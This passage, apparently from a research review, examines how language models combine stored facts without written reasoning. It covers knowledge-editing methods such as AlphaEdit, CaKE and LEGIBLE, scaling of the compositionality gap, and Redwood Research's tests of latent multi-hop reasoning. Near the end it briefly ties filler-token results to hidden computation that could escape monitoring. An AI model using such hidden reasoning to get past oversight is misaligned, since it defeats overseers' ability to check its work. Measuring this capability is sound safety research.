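For natural facts, researchers could take a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, and count how often the text uses each fact after an indirect description of its subject. If exposure in second position matters, that count should predict which questions the model gets right, even among facts that are equally common and that the model knows equally well. Researchers would have to exclude documents that mention both the first entity and the answer, since those can produce false successes. The correlation could still have another cause, so the most convincing evidence would come from removing the indirect descriptions for a random half of the facts and pretraining a model on the remaining text. If the model combined facts from both halves equally well, exposure in second position could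 not explain why Python works and Hay does not.

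## Can a newly taught fact be made to combine with old ones?

Facts change after a model is trained, and retraining it for every change would be too expensive. Developers instead try to correct individual facts, which is called knowledge editing. Suppose a model has learned that Anna is a citizen of France, and a developer teaches it that she is now a citizen of Japan. When asked for the head of state of Anna's country, the model should name the Emperor of Japan. But a model can state her new citizenship correctly and still name the president of France.

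Like the question about Kevin and Python, this one joins a newly taught fact to one from pretraining. But Anna's new citizenship has to replace one the model had already learned, whereas the model had learned nothing about Kevin before.

### Testing the consequences of an edit

Early tests of knowledge editing mostly checked whether a model could give the new fact in different wordings and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added questions whose answers should change because of the edit. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. The benchmark has 9,218 chains of two to four facts with invented changes and 1,868 with real ones.

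Before any editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After being edited with a method called MEMIT, it could recall 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions. Chain of thought raised this to 11.8%, a much smaller gain than in the experiments with invented couples. This may be partly due to GPT-J itself, since chain of thought did not improve its score before the edits.

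*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests several kinds of consequences of an edit. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, one test checks whether the model can name the profession of Prince's sibling. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so another test checks whether the model can name the sibling of the label's founder.

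The best average scores came from putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. For a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, this beat an editing method called ROME by 29 percentage points on average. However, it makes the task easier, because the model can read the new fact instead of recalling it. Someone also has to supply that fact with every relevant question.

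### An average that hides the failure

Anna's citizenship is the first hop in the question about her head of state, so the newly taught word, "Japan", is the bridge entity. The model has to continue from it to a fact it had already learned. Suppose the developer instead teaches the model that Japan's official language is Korean, then asks for the official language of a Japanese citizen's country. This edits the second hop. The newly taught word, "Korean", is now the answer, and training has just made the model more likely to output it.

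*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* shows how much this difference matters. Of its 300 two-hop MQuAKE cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 end in a newly taught word and only 59 require the model to continue from one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the three models in the study answered 81% to 89% of the questions that end in the new word. On a larger set of 213 questions that continue from it, they answered only about 30%. With 81% and 30%, the average over the 300 cases would be

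$$\frac{241 \times 0.81 + 59 \times 0.30}{300} \approx 71\%,$$

which matches the overall score for Qwen2.5. A reader who saw only the 71% would think that fine-tuning mostly works.

Even the high scores on second-hop edits are weak evidence of composition. For each case, the model received its own small set of additional weights and was trained on the same few sentences 40 times, so it may have become likely to say "Korean" in reply to almost any question about a language. Fine-tuning did damage similar facts. Afterward, Qwen2.5 could still answer only 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly about other subjects of the same relation.

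These scores therefore don't refute the prediction, based on the small models of Zhang and colleagues, that a model would fail to combine a familiar first fact with a newly taught second one. A better test would teach many new facts at once, so that the model had to choose among many new answers.

### Editing the weights directly

Some methods calculate a change to particular weights instead of training on sentences. They treat a weight matrix $W$ in an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key $k$, which encodes a subject and a relation, into a value $v$, which encodes the object:

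$$Wk = v.$$

To change Anna's citizenship, the method looks for a small change to $W$ that makes her key produce the value for Japan. This is difficult because the model also uses the same matrix for many other facts.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect those facts by allowing only changes that leave their values alone. They collect the keys of many known facts in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. Given the keys $K_1$ and desired values $V_1$ of the new facts, the method finds the change $\Delta$ that minimises

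$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2.$$

The first term fits the new facts, and the second keeps the change small. For the old facts, $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, so their values stay the same. In practice, the protection is approximate, because the researchers estimate $K_0$ from a sample of facts and treat very small values as zero. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on a test of the new facts, and MEMIT scored 65.7%.

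The weakness appears when the edited fact is the second hop. AlphaEdit changes early layers, where the model processes the name of the subject. If the question mentions only "Anna's country", the model may identify Japan only after those layers, too late to trigger the edit. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *CaKE* and add that methods that edit late layers have the opposite problem, because the first hop may finish before the model reaches the edit.

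The results for AlphaEdit in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* fit the explanation. The table shows its accuracy on two-hop questions, according to which facts were new:

| Newly taught fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second only | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Both | 10% | 2% | 2% |

*ACE*, another study of knowledge editing, also reports that failures are especially severe when the question doesn't name the subject of the edited fact. The older results from RippleEdits are less clear. ROME, which also edits early layers, scored about 38% on both kinds of composition in GPT-2. In those tests, the model could write up to 20 tokens and was marked correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in them, so it may sometimes have named the intermediate entity first.

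AlphaEdit and fine-tuning have opposite strengths, which makes averages even more misleading. On the 300 mixed cases, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 71% and AlphaEdit 19%. On the 213 questions where the model had to continue from the new fact, AlphaEdit scored 53% and fine-tuning 30%.

### Writing practice questions for every edit

Yao and colleagues looked for the cause of two-hop failures in unedited models before designing their own method. In some of Llama 3 8B's failures, the bridge entity worked in other questions. The bridge appeared at the last token in 60% of these cases, but the answer appeared there in only 23%. In other failures, the bridge did not work in any question the researchers tried. It reached the last token in only 18% of these cases, at layer 21 of 32 on average. The researchers concluded that the information about the bridge is sometimes too weak and sometimes fails to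 arrive in time.

Their remedy, CaKE, trains the model on exercises that use the new fact, written by another language model. If the new fact is that someone is a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people in red, blue and green clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another describes a book with Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page shows the person's country. The model has to recall Japan and then use it. Because the page numbers are invented, the training data doesn't contain the answers to the test questions.

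In the CaKE paper's own tests, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops to 57.3%, compared with 27.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found a smaller gap, with 75% for CaKE and 68% for fine-tuning, but it used only two-hop questions and gave the fine-tuned model six paraphrases of each new fact. CaKE had no clear advantage there on questions that continue from the new fact.

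The same comparison includes two more recent methods. In self-distillation, which Gao and colleagues proposed, the model reads the new fact in its prompt, writes and answers multi-hop questions about it, then trains on its own answers. BRACE, by Tang and colleagues, describes the bridge the same way in every training sentence, for example as "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota", so that the two hops share a description. Both methods did slightly better than fine-tuning, but the test may be unfavourable to BRACE, which Tang and colleagues designed for teaching two new facts rather than one.

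### What does the model take Anna's country to be?

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* argues that these methods give models more practice at reasoning they can already do. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. With their original facts, they could combine the facts in about half of the same chains without chain of thought. Its author, Zhiyun Shi, therefore examined how the model represents the bridge.

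Shi first used patching on unedited models, replacing the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Anna" with the state at the country's name in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5, patching at a layer between 2 and 10 raised accuracy on the second hop from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question contained the country's name. Patching at late layers had little effect, as the timing explanation would predict.

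Shi tested where the model stops needing the bridge by preventing later tokens from reading it at or above a chosen layer. Blocking from layer 24 of 28 left almost all of Qwen2.5's correct answers intact, so the second hop seems to use the bridge over a long range of layers and finish by layer 24. But blocking from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers across the three models. The remaining correct answers must have had another source, perhaps a shortcut or information that had already moved to later tokens.

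Shi then measured how far the bridge's hidden state was from the new country's after an edit, using the squared distance between them divided by the squared length of the new country's state. Zero means that the states are identical. At layer 24, the median distance rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after fine-tuning and to 0.82 after CaKE. The bridge was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. So the model had learned to answer "Japan", but its representation of "the country of citizenship of Anna" usually remained closer to that of France.

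The fine-tuned model's mistakes were often consistent with this. After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, it still named Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. After learning that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country, repeating the new fact instead of using it to find the language.

A final patching experiment tested whether the bridge causes these mistakes. In the edited versions of Qwen2.5, Shi replaced only the state at the bridge with the original model's state for the new entity. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% for every baseline method used to teach the fact. When the replacement state was for the old entity or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the stored second fact was usable and that the representation of the bridge was a large part of the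 problem.

### The three parts of LEGIBLE

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, trains the bridge to match the state that had worked in the patching experiments. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}\right).$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the sentence "Anna is a citizen of Japan" and its paraphrases. It teaches the model to state the fact.

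The second part changes the bridge. Let $h_t(\text{Anna's country})$ be the hidden state of the model in training after layer $t$, at the end of such a description. Let $e_t(\text{Japan})$ be the state of the original model after the same layer when it reads "This is about Japan". The loss is the relative distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t(\text{Anna's country}) - e_t(\text{Japan})\|^2}{\|e_t(\text{Japan})\|^2}.$$

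Layer $t$ is where the second hop stops depending on the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5. The model generates the descriptions of each relation, so nobody has to write them.

The third part keeps the edit from spreading. Without it, the model might learn that everyone's country is Japan. For three other people $s'$, it penalises any movement away from the state $h_t^{0}$ that the original model had:

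$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s'} \frac{\|h_t(\text{country of } s') - h_t^{0}(\text{country of } s')\|^2}{\|h_t^{0}(\text{country of } s')\|^2}.$$

The method uses a weight of $w = 3$. With $w = 0$, it is ordinary fine-tuning and scores 30% on the questions that continue from the new fact. Even $w = 0.1$ raises this to 51%.

Balesni and colleagues had also rewarded the model for representing the bridge, but their targets were the entity's form as an output or as a raw input. Shi compared these kinds of target with the model's state after reading the entity's name, holding everything else constant. Pulling the bridge towards the output form gave 22–23%, and towards the raw input form 25–27%, both below ordinary fine-tuning. Pulling it towards the state after reading the name gave 62–71%. The target makes a large difference, so the failure of Balesni and colleagues doesn't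 show that supervising the bridge is useless.

### How well does it work?

The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions where the model has to continue from the newly taught fact. The last column shows how many facts about other subjects of the same relation were retained after the edit, as a range over the three models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Similar facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
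| Original facts, no edit | 54% | 51% | 52% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 26–42% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 25–39% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 38% | 38% | 33–43% |
| BRACE | 36% | 37% | 36% | 37–48% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 93–99% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 46–66% |

LEGIBLE clearly works best on these questions, and it needs no multi-hop examples. With it, models answered 49% to 63% of the RippleEdits questions that continue from a new fact, about twice as many as with CaKE. On the benchmark with Kevin and Python, Llama 3 8B reached 49% with LEGIBLE and Qwen2.5 reached 41%, so they combined roughly 73% and 62% of the pairs they knew. After ordinary fine-tuning, they combined only about 25% and 17%.

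Surprisingly, the models combined newly taught facts more often than their original ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an edit changes the answer as well as the bridge, and the new answer may be easier to recall. A further experiment on Qwen2.5 kept the bridges and answers the same. Shi used LEGIBLE to reteach the model first facts it already knew, and accuracy on the original questions rose from 54% to 67%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. The original facts had therefore also been stored in a form that made them hard to combine.

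The scores depend on lenient marking, though. The test accepted the right answer anywhere in a short reply, so a model could name the bridge first. Under a stricter rule that rejected such replies, Qwen2.5's score fell from 71% to 50% on LEGIBLE and from 54% to 35% on the original facts, but the ranking stayed the same.

The damage to similar facts is a more serious practical problem. After a single case, Llama 3 8B with LEGIBLE kept only 46% of the similar facts it had known. AlphaEdit kept 99%, and with Qwen2.5 it nearly matched the model's success with its original facts. A developer who only needed to correct the first hop might prefer AlphaEdit. On second-hop edits, however, LEGIBLE scored 73% to 94%. The same doubt applies to these scores as to fine-tuning, because the answer is the word the model has just learned to say. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5, using 30 other subjects instead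 of three in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ raised the share of similar facts kept from 64% to 80%.

### Would it help with Russ and Hay?

The evidence for LEGIBLE comes from one single-author preprint, which tested models with at most 14 billion parameters. At that size, Qwen2.5 still scored 78% with LEGIBLE and 38% with fine-tuning, but the largest models are far bigger. Most of the edits were also small and separate, each with its own additional weights. On the benchmark with Kevin and Python, the model learned 20 facts at once. When Shi retaught 213 known facts together, accuracy on questions with new second hops rose from 75% to 81%, compared with 89% when he taught them separately.

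The method also helps only with the facts it reteaches. After Shi retaught Qwen2.5 120 facts of one relation, the model's ability to combine other facts of that relation hardly changed (54% before and 56% after). LEGIBLE therefore doesn't seem to teach the model a general way of combining facts, and someone would have to apply it to every fact that might serve as a first hop.

Most importantly for the two-hop curse, every bridge was an entity the model already knew. Some MQuAKE chains consist of two newly taught facts, and LEGIBLE answered 85% to 89% of those questions correctly. But the bridge was a real entity, the model learned both facts in the same small set of weights, and the answer was one of the few words it had just been trained on. This made the task much easier than the test with the invented couples, where the model had to choose the right city from hundreds. Other experiments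 in the paper used an invented person or an invented relation, but none taught a chain in which the bridge and both facts were invented.

LEGIBLE may not work there. The state for "This is about Japan" already leads to Japan's capital, language and head of state. The original model's state for "This is about Hay" doesn't lead to Hay's birthplace, because the model hasn't learned it yet. A direct test would first teach the birthplaces, take new target states from the resulting model, and then use LEGIBLE to teach the marriages. If the model still couldn't get from Russ to Showing, a good representation of the bridge would not be enough, and the second fact would probably also need the kind of exposure that the fact about Python's creator had in pretraining.

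## Does the gap shrink as models grow?

Shi tested LEGIBLE on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Repairs like it would matter less if larger models combined facts well without help, but the evidence is mixed. The compositionality gap was no smaller in larger versions of GPT-3, but it clearly shrinks with size in two newer model families.

The gap can be misleading when comparing models of different sizes, because the larger model's score also covers facts that the smaller model doesn't know. The table shows how this could affect two hypothetical models that answer the same 100 two-hop questions.

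| | Pairs of facts known | Pairs combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Large model, same 40 pairs | 40 | 32 | 20% |
| Large model, 40 further pairs | 40 | 16 | 60% |
| Large model, all pairs | 80 | 48 | 40% |

The large model has twice the small model's two-hop accuracy and is much better at combining the pairs that both models know. Its gap is still 40% because the pairs that only it knows are harder to combine. So models can get better at combining facts as they grow even if the gap stays flat, as it did for GPT-3.

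When Yang and colleagues compared models only on SOCRATES questions whose single facts they all knew, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. The larger models' advantage over the smaller ones was much greater with chain of thought.

### Does each hop get stronger?

In their first study, Yang and colleagues looked for each hop separately inside three sizes of Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

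To test for the first hop, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" favoured "Stevie". They then replaced the song with one by another singer, such as "Thriller", or changed the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the original phrase favoured "Stevie" more strongly, they counted this as evidence of the first hop. Changing the relation is a useful check because a model could pass the song-replacement test just by associating "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder.

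For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ after the two prompts, the consistency score is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(p_i \log q_i + q_i \log p_i\right).$$

Higher scores indicate more similar predictions. The researchers then moved the hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ slightly in the direction that most increased the bridge entity's recall score $R$:

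$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \nabla R(\mathbf{x}).$$

If $C$ rises as $\alpha$ increases from zero, stronger recall of Stevie Wonder brings the two-hop prediction closer to the direct one. This suggests that the model uses that recall to find the answer.

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the most favourable layer. Chance is 50% in every row.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
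|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, first entity replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop became stronger with model size, but the second did not. When the first entity was replaced, the number of prompt types in which more than 80% of prompts passed the first-hop test also rose, from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. The number that met the same threshold for the second hop fell from 10 to 5.

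Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain GPT-3's flat gap. Larger models may get better at identifying the bridge entity without getting better at using it. However, the second-hop test examines one layer at a time and records only whether a small change helps, not how much. If a large model already recalls Stevie Wonder strongly, strengthening that recall might not help, even if the model does use it to find his mother. The tests also don't check whether the final answer is correct, so they can't show how the compositionality gap changed.

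### A smaller gap in newer families

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap directly. In Llama 3, it fell from 72% with one billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, and in OLMo 2, it fell from 74% with one billion to 49% with 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion one. This comparison is imperfect because only the largest model had extra training to follow instructions.

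These figures come from four tasks with 100 examples each. One task asks for the capital of the country that contains a given park, and another for the birth year of a book's author. The third asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, and the fourth for the result of adding 100 to a number and then doubling the sum. The average can hide large differences between tasks. Across a wider set of 18 tasks, the gap in Llama 3 3B ranged from 20% to 100%.

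The prompts may also enlarge the gap, because they contain ten examples, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" followed by 1935, but no description of the task. A model could know both facts and still fail to infer that it should give the birth year of the song's artist, here Elvis Presley. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a written instruction, the gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. They didn't repeat this test with the 405-billion-parameter model, so the apparent plateau may partly reflect the original prompts.

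A smaller gap also doesn't prove that a model composes more. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not screen out questions whose first entity and answer appear in the same documents, but they did use the logit lens to examine correct answers from Llama 3 3B. In the Spanish task, the English antonym appeared before its translation. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director.

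The model may have gone straight from the film to the year, or it may have represented the director in a form that the logit lens can't read. Seemingly direct answers like this were more common in tasks where adding the same vector to any input's vector gives a result close to the answer's vector. The model may treat each of these tasks as a single relation. If larger models learn more direct links, their gap will shrink even without any improvement in composition.

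### Why reasoning models are a separate case

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave two of them up to 2,000 tokens for this and compared each with an ordinary model of the same generation. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. It was 31% for DeepSeek's R1 and 41% for DeepSeek's V3.

These improvements don't show better latent composition, because a reasoning model can write out the bridge entity in text the user may never see. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the bridge entity.

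The 31% that remained for R1 is surprising, given how well GPT-4o did with chain of thought on SOCRATES. The missing task description may partly explain it, since a model can write at length and still infer the wrong rule.

### Can a model be too large?

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that extra parameters can even make performance worse. The researchers, a different group from the one that studied grokking, trained Llama-style models from scratch on collections of facts in which some facts follow from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. They withheld some of the facts that a model could deduce and asked it to choose the missing entity in each from ten options.

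As the models grew, their loss on the training facts kept falling, but their loss on the withheld facts fell at first and then rose. The largest models memorised the training facts best, but some smaller models were better at inferring the withheld ones.

In the version of this work published in 2026, larger models do worse only after prolonged training, when they fit the training facts too closely to handle new ones well. At their best point during training, they can match the best smaller model. Karmim and colleagues cite the work for a broader claim, that scaling can make composition worse by favouring memorisation.

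In the grokking experiments, much longer training had the opposite effect and eventually produced composition. Weight decay may be one reason, since it helped the grokking models generalise sooner and Wang and colleagues trained without it. The tasks also differ, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the smallest model that could reach the best performance on each collection of facts. They found that its size depends on what they call graph search entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a random walk from entity to entity:

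$$H(G) = N_e\left(\log \lambda + H_r\right).$$

Here, $N_e$ is the number of entities, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are connected. It tends to be larger when entities have more connections. $H_r$ is the uncertainty about which relation the next step will follow. The best size grew by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of this entropy, or

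$$\frac{1}{124} \approx 0.008 \text{ bits per parameter}.$$

The researchers derived this rate from artificial data, but it also came close to predicting the best size for 310,116 real facts from the Freebase database.

The figure is far smaller than the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for storing simple facts. This doesn't mean that composition needs 250 times as many parameters as storage, because the figure measures the uncertainty in moving between facts, not the information needed to record them.

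The test also differs from a two-hop question because it asks about a "grandfather", so the model must infer the rule that a grandfather is a father's father. Wang and colleagues don't restrict the score to cases where the model knows both underlying facts, so a wrong answer could come from missing knowledge or from failure to learn the rule. Their U-shaped curve is evidence about inference from stored facts, but it doesn't measure the compositionality gap.

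### Why do the studies disagree?

The choice of facts alone can greatly change the measured gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on 20 famous chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The model knew almost all the individual facts and answered 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly, which implies a gap of about 40%. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 72% for a Llama 3 model of the same size. The famous chains probably offer more shortcuts, and their questions state the task in words. The 40% figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only 20 chains.

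Shortcuts can also distort comparisons between model sizes. If larger models memorise more links between first entities and answers, a test that doesn't screen out these shortcuts will overstate how much size helps composition. SOCRATES does screen them out, which may be one reason larger models gained little on it. But most SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge, which is unusually hard, so its results may understate the benefit of size for other facts.

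A model's parameter count also doesn't show how its parameters are arranged. Extra layers leave more room for a second lookup after the first, while wider layers mainly add capacity within each step. Depth and width usually grow together in released model families, so a smaller gap in a larger model doesn't show which one helped.

Some of the larger models that Wang and colleagues trained have fewer layers than smaller ones. Their 42-million-parameter model has 16 layers, but the 84-million-parameter model has eight. The model with 336 million parameters has 32 layers, and the one with 671 million has 16. Some of the differences they attribute to size might therefore come from depth. Training models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers would help to separate the two effects.

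Training data may matter more than either. Karmim and colleagues tested GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters on people who had never appeared in chained facts during training. All three models correctly answered 93% to 94% of questions about single facts but only 1% of two-hop questions, so a sixfold increase in parameters didn't make up for the missing training examples.

When Wang and colleagues increased the number of training facts, the models made better inferences and the best model size grew. If a developer trains its larger models on more or different text, some of their improvement over its smaller models may come from the text rather than the added parameters.

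### What these families can't tell us about frontier models

The results for Llama 3 allow very different predictions. Between one billion and 405 billion parameters, the gap fell by an average of about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. If that rate continued, the gap would close at roughly 500 trillion parameters. If the plateau after 70 billion is real, adding parameters alone might never close it. Four tasks and one differently trained model are too little evidence to choose between these predictions.

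Frontier models also differ from these families in their data and training methods, and developers often don't publish the models' sizes. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced Qwen2.5's failures on questions about dates while barely changing what it knew, so a newer model could combine facts better without being larger. Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-4 on Redwood Research's two-hop questions, but for these reasons we can't attribute the improvement to size, and part of it may come from Gemini 3 Pro knowing more single facts.

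Very large models can still have a substantial gap. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. Even when the models knew every individual fact, they combined only 37% to 64% of the pairs, a gap of 36% to 63%. The models come from different developers, so the differences between them don't show the effect of size.

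## How many hops can the strongest models of 2026 make without writing them out?

The test on which Gemini 3 Pro did much better than GPT-4 also includes questions with three and four hops. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published it in January 2026. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer immediately.

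### Why the bridge is a number

Most of the questions start with a whole-number fact, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The second hop uses that number to find the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of an award that many years after 1900. Longer questions go on to the state's motto or flower, or the winner's date of birth.

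This design makes guessing and memorisation less useful. Each kind of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%, and the same is true of the intermediate values. A model is also unlikely to have read the combined answer, because only a coincidence connects Tesla's age with radon. Press and colleagues made a similar assumption about their celebrity questions and were wrong, but it is more plausible here because many texts connect a celebrity with the capital of a country.

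Redwood also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. A two-hop question that used the phrase would then need only one lookup.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could reason in writing. Its failures without written reasoning are therefore almost never due to missing facts. Older models may lack more of the facts. Their scores are raw accuracies, so one minus the score would overstate their compositionality gap.

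### What filler tokens add

GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. The table shows results for two newer models with and without filler tokens. The filler tokens here are the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
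| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance, a steeper fall than the shorter questions would suggest. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three hops is a little over half its accuracy on two. If a fourth hop had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, the model would have answered about a fifth of the four-hop questions correctly. The fall may be steeper because the model runs out of layers after about three lookups, but the longer questions also use different mixtures of facts. Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5, so newer models don't always do better.

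The experimenter supplies the filler, so the model still writes nothing before its answer. Filler adds positions but no layers. A result that emerges in layer 20 still can't reach layer 10, so the benefit must come from extra parallel computation. Perhaps the additional positions give the model more chances to recall the bridge early enough, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. A second copy has the advantage that its first words can draw on the whole first copy. For the models where Redwood could vary the amount reliably, accuracy rose smoothly with more filler or more repeats. Redwood considers the scores with filler more relevant to safety, because a model at work usually has plenty of tokens on which it could do hidden computation.

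Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain than the others because its users can't switch off its reasoning. Redwood wrote the opening of the model's reply, showed it 20 worked examples, and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual format may have lowered the scores. The model may also have sometimes reasoned, with the service that relayed its replies leaving the reasoning out. Redwood put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results at a little under 10%. The near-chance scores on four hops are evidence against it, because written reasoning should have helped there too. Redwood also limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made little difference.

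How the models compare also depends on the choice of facts. On a subset of two-hop questions that led only to elements and states, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Redwood tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award.

### Two facts at once, or one after the other

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. He turned this prediction into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

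Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Redwood then wrote larger sets of both kinds:

| Model and prompt | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, question repeated five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 89.0% | 36.0% |

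Both tasks require the model to recall two facts and add them. It can recall both facts at once, but to name the element it must also finish the addition early enough to look the element up. Wang and colleagues found the same difference in small models between comparing two stored values and following one fact to the next.

Precision may also matter. When Gemini added six facts, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, with a typical total close to 300. A model that represents a sum only approximately will sometimes round to the right number, but in a chain, a bridge that is off by one leads to a different element. Redwood found that models were better at adding several facts than at following a chain with the same number of hops, though by less than it had expected.

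### Does GPT-6 Astra make four or five hops?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That month, Rohan Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions he had written. He told the models to give the final answer on the "very first token", with no steps or explanation. He asked each model 22 of the questions 20 times each and the other two 50 times each, for 540 replies per model.

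Sol's and Astra's replies contained no written reasoning, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for each. Subramani notes that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it were working through them in hidden text. He had suspected that earlier reports of Astra's ability to answer without reasoning came from training on the test problems, but that could hardly explain success on questions he had just made up.

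His most informative example is a chain that he shortened one step at a time. The longest version starts with Albert Einstein. The model has to find the city where he was born, the longest river that flows through it, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, the inventor whose name the capital's airport bears, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number.

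| Starting point | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The step count includes counting the letters, which is not an ordinary lookup. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two to three. He warns that his chart labels may undercount the hops by one.

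In the first two rows, accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when Astra had to recall Einstein's birthplace before the other steps. Einstein's birthplace is an easy fact, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, and the extra step itself probably caused the drop. The 62% and 70% for Ulm and the Danube are too close to tell apart with 50 runs each.

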